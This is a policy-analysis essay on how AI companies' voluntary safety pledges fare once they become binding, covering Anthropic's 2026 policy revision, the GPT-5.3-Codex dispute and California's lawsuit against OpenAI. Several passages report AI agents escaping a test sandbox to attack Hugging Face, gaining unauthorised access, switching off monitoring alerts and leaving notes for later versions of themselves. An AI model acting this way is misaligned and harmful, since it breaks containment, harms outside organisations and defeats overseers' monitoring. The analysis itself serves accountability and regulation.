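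States have similar laws and do not have to wait for the FTC. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. In California a company can face a penalty for its first violation, and the state's November suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). The suit claims unfair competition and public nuisance, so even the official who negotiated the memorandum is relying on more general laws.

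### Comparing the three routes

| | Agreement with an attorney general | Article 9 commitments | Deception law and consent orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining leverage | The company wants approval for a restructuring | The company wants to avoid a finding against it and a possible fine | The company wants to settle claims about a false statement |
| Precision of the baseline | Clear on who holds which power, vague on how they must use it | High in the Microsoft case | As precise as the company's own words, though an order can add detail |
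| Duration | Until both sides agree to end it | Usually fixed; five years for Microsoft | A promise lasts until the company withdraws it; an order usually lasts 20 years |
| Coverage of rivals | None | None | All companies, but only for what each has said |

Leverage matters most, and it can disappear quickly. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the most leverage before OpenAI restructured, and they could not make the same demand of Anthropic, which was already a public benefit corporation. A regulator with such leverage should use it to secure at least one numerical commitment that outsiders can check. The two states mostly secured powers and procedures. That was reasonable in 2025, when nobody knew how many days of testing a model needed, but they could also have required OpenAI to give outside testers at least as much time as it had given them for its previous major model.

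The lack of coverage mattered less in Microsoft's case because the Commission was concerned about one company's dominance. In AI, a competitor can release an equally dangerous model. If the OpenAI committee delayed a model for a month because its safeguards were inadequate, the memorandum would not stop Google or xAI from releasing one with the same flaw in the meantime.

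## How companies respond when voluntary measures become binding

A company that expects a law to make its current safety practices binding may weaken them first. It may give testers fewer days, publish a vaguer promise or leave a voluntary scheme before the scheme gains legal force. Whether such a law makes AI models safer depends on how common these reactions are and on how many promises companies would have dropped without it.

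### The ratchet effect

The economist Martin Weitzman modelled the basic problem in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). In planned economies, a factory typically earned a bonus for beating its production target, but planners raised the next target if it did well. Its manager therefore had a reason to produce less than the factory could, to avoid harder targets in later years.

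Suppose the factory earns a bonus *b* for each unit above its target, and planners add a share *λ* of any excess to the next target. An extra unit earns *b* today but raises the next target by *λ* and later targets by steadily smaller amounts. Discounted at an interest rate of *r*, the lost bonuses are worth *bλ*/(*r* + *λ*) today, so the factory gains only *br*/(*r* + *λ*). If the interest rate is 10% and planners add half of any excess, the factory keeps a sixth of its bonus.

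An AI company would face a similar choice. Suppose it gives outside testers four weeks with each model. A fifth week this year would bring in $3 million more than it cost, because a large customer wants it. Next year competition will be tighter, and a fifth week would cost $5 million more than it brought in. The company's decision depends on how the law sets next year's minimum:

| Next year's minimum | Gain this year | Cost next year | Total | Does the company add a week? |
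|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at four weeks | $3m | $0 | $3m | Yes |
| The company's own practice this year | $3m | $5m | −$2m | No |
| The average of ten companies, including this one | $3m | $0.5m | $2.5m | Yes |
| The average of the other nine | $3m | $0 | $3m | Yes |

Under a ratchet on its own practice, the company does not add a week that it would otherwise have added voluntarily. It would still add the week if doing so cost only $1 million next year, so a ratchet does little harm to practices that are cheap to continue.

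In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1988), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed that a company with low costs may act as if its costs were high, because the regulator would otherwise demand more of it. The regulator could prevent this by promising not to use what it learns from a company's good performance, but few companies would believe a promise that the next regulator could break. Utility regulators partly solve the problem by fixing prices for several years at a time, so that a company keeps its savings until the next review. A law on AI testing could similarly fix the minimum number of testing days for two years, though the number might be out of date by the end.

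### A duty that follows the whole industry

In the third row of the table, the company's extra week raises the ten-company average by a tenth of a week, so it costs the company only $0.5 million. In the fourth row, the average excludes the company, which removes this cost. Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) proposed a similar method for regulated monopolies, in which each company's price depends on the costs of comparable companies. The "state of the art" standard in the EU's AI Act works roughly like this.

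But if all ten companies add a week, the average rises by a week and each ends up $2 million worse off. They would all gain by agreeing to stay at four weeks. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for a similar agreement with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, and most belong to the same industry association, so a regulator that relied on industry averages would have to watch for such agreements.

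### Four ways to respond

A company that has promised three weeks of outside testing, and expects the promise to become binding, can respond in four main ways:

| Response | What the company does | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Gives testers three weeks with every model | The testers' records |
| Dilution | Rewrites the promise as "appropriate outside testing" | The old and new wording |
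| Withdrawal | Cancels the promise before the law takes effect | The cancelled promise |
| Holding back | Decides against a fourth week, or provides one without telling anyone | Usually nothing |

Outsiders rarely learn about a safety measure that a company considered and never adopted, so the available evidence probably understates holding back.

Dilution is also easy to overstate, because a promise that weakens after a law appears might have weakened anyway. Companies weaken or reinterpret their promises even when no law requires them to keep them. Gallagher gives an example from xAI in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, before California passed SB 53, the company published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and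 argued that the limit did not apply to coding models.

### What platforms dropped from the EU's disinformation code

The EU's code on disinformation is an unusually good test because the same companies chose their commitments twice, once when the code was purely voluntary and again just before it gained legal weight. The code dates from 2018, and its signatories strengthened it in 2022. Each online service picks which of the code's measures to sign, such as working with fact-checkers or giving researchers access to data. On 1 July 2025 it became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms.

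The EU's disinformation code became only partly binding when it was integrated into the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) describes the code as a benchmark for judging whether platforms comply with the act, and independent auditors now check every year whether signatories keep their commitments. Platforms may still refuse to sign. According to LexBlog, breaking the code does not in itself violate the act, although refusing to take part without a proper explanation can count against a platform.

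In January 2025 Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok submitted new lists of commitments for their eleven services. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025), by an advocacy group that has itself signed the code, compares them with the lists from 2022. Each service counts separately, so a measure that five services signed counts five times:

| Subject | Signed in 2022 | Signed in 2025 | Change |
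|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Other advertising | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Manipulation of services | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Monitoring and running the code | 365 | 313 | −14% |
| Total | 855 | 586 | −31% |

The group's fuller report, *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, uses slightly different counts but also finds a 31% cut. That figure understates the companies' withdrawal, because more than 40% of the original commitments were about running the code itself. Without those, the total fell 44%, from 490 to 273.

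Some companies linked their decisions to the change in the code's status. A Google executive wrote to the Commission that the company would leave all the fact-checking commitments before the code came under the act, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped measures on media literacy and safe design, and said the terms were too vague. But the code came with reporting requirements and indicators for each commitment, and Democracy Reporting International argues that this made it easier to audit than the act.

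Other explanations are less convincing. LinkedIn said fact-checking was out of proportion to its risks, yet its own 2024 assessment had rated the risk from election misinformation as high. Google and TikTok said the measures on political advertising no longer applied because they did not allow such advertising. This explanation accounts for 48 of the 269 lost commitments. Google had announced its ban in response to a separate EU law on political advertising that was about to take effect. Leaving a regulated business is also a form of withdrawal, though an AI company is unlikely to stop releasing models to avoid testing them.

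Politics may also have played a part, since Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme on 7 January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office. But Facebook kept 9 of its 11 fact-checking commitments, though it warned that it might review them, while each of Microsoft's three services cut its overall commitments by more than half. This suggests that politics was not the main cause, since Meta should then have cut the most. Meta's messaging apps, which were in principle outside the act, cut their overall commitments by only 9%. That is consistent with companies cutting commitments to avoid the new legal risk, but the apps had signed few measures to begin with.

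It is harder to tell how much protection the public lost. Google had never used fact-checks to moderate content, so part of what it withdrew was a commitment it had never carried out. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) compared the platforms' reports with a survey of fact-checkers from 21 EU countries. The fact-checkers rarely knew whether their work had led a platform to label a post or show it to fewer people, and none of them reported an agreement with LinkedIn. On giving fact-checkers access to data, Botan rated TikTok's compliance as partial and the other three companies' as low.

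At least one working feature disappeared. In June 2025, weeks before the code changed status, Google announced that it would stop showing a summary of fact-checks in search results, according to *Report September 2025* (2025), filed under the code. Empty promises also have some value, because outsiders can cite them in complaints.

X, formerly Twitter, left the EU's disinformation code entirely in 2023. eucrim's *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation* reports that the responsible commissioner replied that fighting disinformation would be a legal duty under the DSA from 25 August that year. A platform that leaves the code therefore still has to reduce the risk from disinformation, but it can choose its own methods, and the Commission has to judge whether they work.

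Platforms sometimes stay with a code when it gains legal weight. According to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*, they had just accepted this change for a code on hate speech. That code mostly covers material that is already illegal, so signing it added less to what platforms had to do. For AI, this suggests that companies are most likely to withdraw from practices that are costly, loosely defined or not really in use. This makes it even more important to take an accurate inventory of current practices before announcing a law.

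### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, was the best-known example of a company restricting itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

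Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company publishes its plans in a "roadmap" of goals, which are not firm commitments. The policy also newly requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, submit some of these reports to outside reviewers, and hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures.

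In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that capability thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Stronger models appeared before longer studies could finish. Without clear evidence, Anthropic found it hard to persuade governments and competitors to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it expected to need later also seemed impossible for one company to provide. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could currently protect model weights against the most capable states.

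According to the policy, if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it is bad for safety to let a company's past guesses about the future bind it too tightly. He thinks the old policy made Anthropic concentrate on a few prominent security measures, perhaps at the expense of ordinary ones. Gallagher reports him saying that it also put an "enormous amount of pressure" on staff to conclude that models lacked the capabilities that would trigger a pause. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But any if-then commitment carries the risk that such pressure will distort judgements,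 because the company that would have to stop also decides whether the condition has been met.

Critics regard Anthropic's revision of its policy as a broken promise. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had described the policy to him as an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people this impression. Gallagher cites the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

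The critics are right that the pledge failed when keeping it would have required a large sacrifice, which is when people most wanted it to hold. But it seems to have worked while Anthropic could meet its conditions without giving up too much. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and to introduce stricter safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky, who is otherwise critical of the old policy, doubts that the company would have been as good at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards without something like it.

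There is no good evidence that SB 53 caused the revision. The law had taken effect less than two months earlier, but Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which means he started months before the governor signed it. Anthropic's announcement lists SB 53 among the policy's successes. The company had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, so it probably had little legal need to remove the pause pledge from its main policy.

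That separate document is a better example of how companies respond when voluntary measures become binding. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the voluntary policy and says it defines levels of risk without requiring particular safeguards. Anthropic says it keeps separate documents because its own policy and the law differ in scope and define catastrophic risk differently. This may well be true, but the separation leaves the more detailed promises in the document that is harder to enforce. OpenAI also has a narrower framework for legal purposes. A legislature could require the legal framework to include every safety commitment a company has published, but that would give companies a reason to publish fewer of them.

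### Why a company may want a rule for everyone

It may seem inconsistent for a company to drop its own pledge while asking governments to regulate the industry. A simple example shows why it need not be. Two companies each choose between three weeks of outside testing and one week. The numbers are their profits in arbitrary units, with A's first:

| | B tests for three weeks | B tests for one week |
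|---|---|---|
| **A tests for three weeks** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A tests for one week** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

Without a rule, A earns more by testing for one week whatever B does. It earns 8 instead of 6 if B tests for longer, and 4 instead of 2 if B also tests for one week. The same is true for B, so both test for one week and earn 4. If a rule binds only A, B still tests for one week and A earns 2. If the rule binds both, each earns 6. A therefore prefers a rule for both companies to no rule, but prefers no rule to being bound alone.

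The order of preference depends on the assumed profits. If a reputation for safety raised A's profit from 2 to 5 when only A tested for three weeks, A would test for longer than a hasty rival even without a rule. This may be the case for cheap safeguards that customers value, but it is less likely for a pause of several months.

Karnofsky only partly accepts this view of the problem. He writes that he does not see the race to build powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he doubts that the other companies would slow down if Anthropic did. In the table, the companies' only problem is that neither can trust the other to test for three weeks. If B thought the danger was imaginary, or cared mainly about being first, it might oppose a rule even if A had promised to follow it.

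### Commitments that depend on rivals

Companies can try to get the benefits of a common rule without a law by making their promises conditional. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracked companies' promises, suggested this approach for measures that are worthwhile only if everyone adopts them. Each company would promise to adopt the measure once it has assurance that the others will, and would explain what counts as assurance. In the example, both companies could safely make such a promise, because neither would have to test for three weeks alone.

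Anthropic's 2026 policy contains commitments of this kind:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly has a highly capable model before anyone else | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier has contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed those competitors' protection, and to delay until it does |
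| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two rows don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies have similar models and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, so a single careless competitor releases it from both of the stronger commitments. It also needs strong evidence about its competitors, which they may not provide. If every company had the same policy, each could wait for proof about the others. An outside evaluator could help if every company gave it access, as four did when METR examined them in early 2026.

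Other clauses let a company relax a safeguard if a rival does. TikTok kept some fact-checking commitments in the disinformation code only on condition that similar services kept theirs. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

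Companies' desire for such clauses is understandable, because one company's refusal to offer a dangerous capability may protect nobody if that capability is already freely available elsewhere. But a clause that lets companies match their rivals would allow the least careful developer to set the level for all. If four companies tested for 20 days and a newcomer tested for 5, the four could cut their testing to 5 days as well. This would increase the danger, because five dangerous models give attackers more opportunities than one.

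METR's first proposal for safety frameworks, in 2023, included an escape clause meant to be embarrassing to use. A company that continued its work because others were rushing ahead would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that the work was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who worked on the proposal, now thinks this language was too strong, because evidence about the risk is rarely so clear. Under a binding law, a regulator could decide instead of the company whether a rival's release had made a safeguard pointless, and would suspend only that safeguard for a limited time.

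### Voluntary programmes in other industries

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the main association of US chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to take part. Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution, accidents and other subjects. For many years the programme did not require outside verification, and members who did not follow the codes faced little risk of punishment.

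*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, improved their environmental performance more slowly than chemical companies outside it. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that participating plants polluted more than comparable plants that did not participate. In separate research, however, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that participation reduced accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. AI companies may likewise put more effort into preventing failures that would hurt their own business than into preventing harm to other people.

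Companies often do more voluntarily when a law seems likely. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) that toxic emissions fell faster in US states with more members of environmental groups, where companies had more reason to expect strict laws. The 33/50 programme fits this pattern because it covered chemicals that Congress was about to regulate more strictly.

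Companies may not keep promises they make under threat of penalties. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examined US industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with clean-air law. It found that plants were more likely to follow through when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and when the plants had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

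These findings appear to conflict with the ratchet effect, which predicts that companies will do less when they expect a law, but the incentive depends on what they expect the law to contain. A company can gain by improving early if legislators threaten to set their own standard, since it may persuade them that no law is needed or at least be ready for one, but it gains by doing less if they say they will bind each company to whatever it does now. A government that wants companies to improve before a law takes effect should therefore announce a common minimum and take any individual baselines from a period before the announcement.

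### The charge that incumbents want to burden their rivals

When a leading company asks for its own practices to become law, critics often suspect that it wants to keep others out of the market. Suppose a safety programme costs $20 million a year whatever the company's size. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $40 billion, but 40% for one with $50 million. If the larger company already runs such a programme, the law raises its smaller rival's costs without raising its own.

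In August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to add monitoring and cybersecurity requirements that would apply while developers train and test their models. This was a change of position on SB 53. The company had lobbied against the bill the year before, and had warned the governor that large companies could absorb compliance costs while young ones often could not. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the new requirements could act as a "moat" around established developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

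The newsletter AI Central makes a similar charge about the White House Accord, arguing that the six signatories already had the internal teams, outside evaluations and board oversight it describes. If Congress turned these practices into law, the signatories would have written the rules in advance, and smaller developers would have to build the same structures from scratch. According to AI Central, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman has also called the companies' safety campaign a strategy to shut out competitors.

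The accord is weak evidence for a moat so far, because it places no burden on anyone outside the group. AI Central itself complains that the accord's terms are weaker than what the companies had publicly demanded. OpenAI's proposal for California would burden rivals more, but it would also bind OpenAI, which said its own stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

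A company's motives also don't settle whether a rule is good. Kimura accepted that the new protections might be necessary as well as convenient for OpenAI. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described alliances between groups that support the same rule for different reasons. Both groups in the title benefited when American towns banned Sunday sales of alcohol, because the Baptists wanted less drinking and the bootleggers wanted less competition. Judging the ban still required looking at how much people drank.

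Codifying existing practice deserves more suspicion than most regulation because the practices come from companies already in the market. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting developers whose models are not especially capable. An exemption based on revenue, like the one in SB 53, goes too far if a small company can build a model as dangerous as a large one's. In that case, the law should apply to both but require only the result, not the incumbent's way of organising the work. A start-up with 30 employees could give independent testers three weeks with its model without having a four-layer control structure or a board committee.

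## Checking compliance and setting penalties

Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to give independent testers three weeks, or 15 working days, with a new model before release. A company gives them eight days but reports 15. Before the company faces a penalty, someone has to notice the shortfall, obtain records that show it, and persuade a court that the law's wording covers it. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the company pays in only about half of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The penalty then has to be large enough to make up for the cases in which the company pays nothing.

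### Who can see a breach, and who pays for looking

| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own reports | Anything the company has noticed and is willing to tell | Faults that its monitoring missed, and facts it would rather hide | The company |
| Outside audits | Records, systems and staff that the auditor may examine | Whatever the contract leaves out | Usually the company |
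| Whistleblowers | What employees did, including what they kept out of the records | Breaches that no employee recognises or dares to report | Nobody in advance, though the employee may lose a job |
| Official inspection | Whatever the law lets officials demand | Records that officials don't know to ask for or can't interpret | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy |

A company's own reports are inexpensive and can cover everything it does except what it fails to notice. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Even when the law applies, the company notifies the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not the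 public. Nobody outside the companies therefore knows how often models escape from tests. Shortened testing is even harder to detect than a hack because it has no victim to raise the alarm.

An auditor with access to the testers would quickly find the missing seven days. Auditors who visit several companies can also compare them. METR, for example, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The weakness of these audits is that the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. A levy on all developers would let the state choose the auditor while the industry still paid.

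Employees may know why the testers lost access, which a log wouldn't show. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging its staff from speaking up about safety. One employee's account can be partial or mistaken, so it is most useful for helping an inspector decide where to look.

Only officials can compel a company to hand over evidence, and the Hugging Face case shows how slow this can be. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including notes that a model had apparently left for later versions of itself. Their letter, sent by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), warned that a court could penalise the company for losing any of it. The same month, the Alabama Attorney General's Office ordered OpenAI to produce documents under the state's law on deceptive trade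 practices (*Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, 2026). California served its own subpoena at the end of September.

California says OpenAI supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. About seven weeks after serving the subpoena, the state went to court and said it still didn't know the full extent of the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state.

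Official inspectors are also paid by a government with its own interests. According to the Los Angeles Times, California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The state still sued OpenAI, but the money could make a future attorney general hesitate to take similar action.

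The easiest reliable way to check a company's report of outside testing is to compare it with the testers' own log. An official with a copy of the log can see, for example, that it records eight days of testing where the report lists 15. The regulator can then save its subpoenas and its few technical staff for cases in which the two disagree or an employee reports that both are wrong.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

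Good records are not enough if the parties disagree about what the company promised. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was therefore treating the model as capable enough to contribute to significant cyber harm, especially if somebody automated its work or used it at scale.

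OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against misalignment for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the release could have violated SB 53, which requires a company to follow its own framework.

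OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had written that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that the model lacked this ability.

That belief rested on indirect evidence from proxy evaluations, which OpenAI has said it relies on because it has no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy. Its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, then confirmed the result. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not show that the new one fell short. It also argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity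 before the release.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

OpenAI's reading makes some technical sense, because a model that can hack but can't work alone for long has less opportunity to undermine its developer. The timing is much harder to defend, because OpenAI published its clarification together with the model that benefited from it. If a company can decide what its own rule means on release day, the rule will rarely stop a release. SB 53's protection for reasonable statements made in good faith might help OpenAI if the state accused it of misleading the public, but it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

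The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The lawsuit the office filed nine months later centres on how OpenAI tested its models. Neither of the two claims is for breach of SB 53, so the case is unlikely to settle what the framework required of GPT-5.3-Codex.

### How an unclear text defeats a baseline

The two sides disagreed about only one kind of model:

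| Model | Safeguards under the Midas Project's reading | Safeguards under OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber risk and long-range autonomy | Required | Required |
| High cyber risk without long-range autonomy | Required | Not required |
| Lower cyber risk | Not required on this ground | Not required on this ground |

Suppose a standstill clause had frozen OpenAI's framework as it stood on 1 January 2026. The clause would forbid OpenAI's clarification if the Midas Project was right about the text, because the clarification would then have removed a safeguard from every model in the middle row. If OpenAI was right, the clarification changed nothing. Using the frozen text as the baseline wouldn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what that text means.

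Even if a regulator accepted OpenAI's reading, it would still have to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI chose the proxy tests, ran them and had its own experts judge the results. Without an independent test, the regulator would have to accept the company's view or guess.

A similar argument arose in July over the framework's highest category, "critical", at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that several experts thought the Hugging Face attack showed models already at that level. One way for a model to qualify is to devise and carry out an entirely new attack strategy against a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The models had found a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's network and then broken into Hugging Face. But reasonable people could argue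 for months about whether the strategy was entirely new, or whether Hugging Face was well defended.

A drafter can prevent much of this. The law could define long-range autonomy by a test result, such as completing half of a fixed set of tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and have outsiders run the test. If no valid test exists, the company should have to assume that the model has the ability. Any rule that delays changes to a framework until 30 days after they are published should also cover clarifications, so that no company can reinterpret its framework to suit a model it is about to sell.

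Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a legislature could apply the same rule to safety frameworks. This would reward careful drafting, but it might also lead companies to add qualifiers such as "where appropriate" or to promise less. The rule would work better alongside a legal minimum that companies don't write themselves.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

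Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit arm, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the 31-page filing concerns both OpenAI's testing and what it told the public.

In the main example, the July attack, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's Office calls this "entirely foreseeable" in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from its models during experiments while assuring the public that it ran such sessions under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs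 in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

According to IBTimes UK, the state also alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, as the Associated Press reported.

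California makes one claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance, which is harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

Neither claim alleges a breach of SB 53 or of the 2025 memorandum on OpenAI's restructuring, and the complaint's title page doesn't cite either one. The state could still argue that violating SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice under the broader law. But the two claims it chose have the advantage of not depending on what OpenAI wrote in its framework or on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

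Bonta wants several remedies:

- court orders that would make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026);
- restitution, which returns money or property acquired through unfair competition;
- disgorgement, which takes away profits from the alleged misconduct;
- civil penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

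The way a court counts violations can matter far more than the penalty for each one, and the total could be tiny. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, at $2,500 per violation, they would owe a total of 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

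The court orders may be the most valuable part, since they could hold OpenAI to a level of monitoring that it can't change. They would need measurable terms, because an order to monitor "adequately" would restart the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex in court.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort since July to understand and address its models' misbehaviour. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. Their disclosures may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but they don't answer the charge that the company misdescribed those precautions. No court had ruled on any of this when the case was last reported in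 November.

In their August letter, the fifteen attorneys general had gone further and asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. Stopping the tests would reduce the danger of another escape, but companies also use them to find out what their models can do. A rule on containing the tests would protect outsiders while letting companies continue testing.

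The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covers more companies but hasn't got as far. It is an investigation of several leading developers and could end in a lawsuit, a consent order or no action. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI, according to the August letter, but criminal charges look less likely. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law generally punishes intentional intrusions, and OpenAI's staff had told the models to hack inside a test, not to break into another company.

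### When a breach pays

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if the saving, *s*, is greater than the expected penalty, *pF*, where *p* is the chance of a penalty and *F* is its size.

Suppose the company in the first example has $20 billion in annual revenue and gains $30 million by cutting the testing short and releasing the model earlier. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows regulators to fine suppliers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which is $600 million here.

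| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $600 million |
| Expected penalty at a 50% chance | $0.5 million | $300 million |
| Does a breach that saves $30 million pay? | Yes, by $29.5 million | No, it loses $270 million |
| Chance of a penalty needed to cancel the saving | Impossible, since even certainty costs only $1 million | 5% |

The company earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, so SB 53's $1 million penalty alone would do little to deter a breach of this size. The EU's maximum fine should deter the company even if officials catch only one breach in ten.

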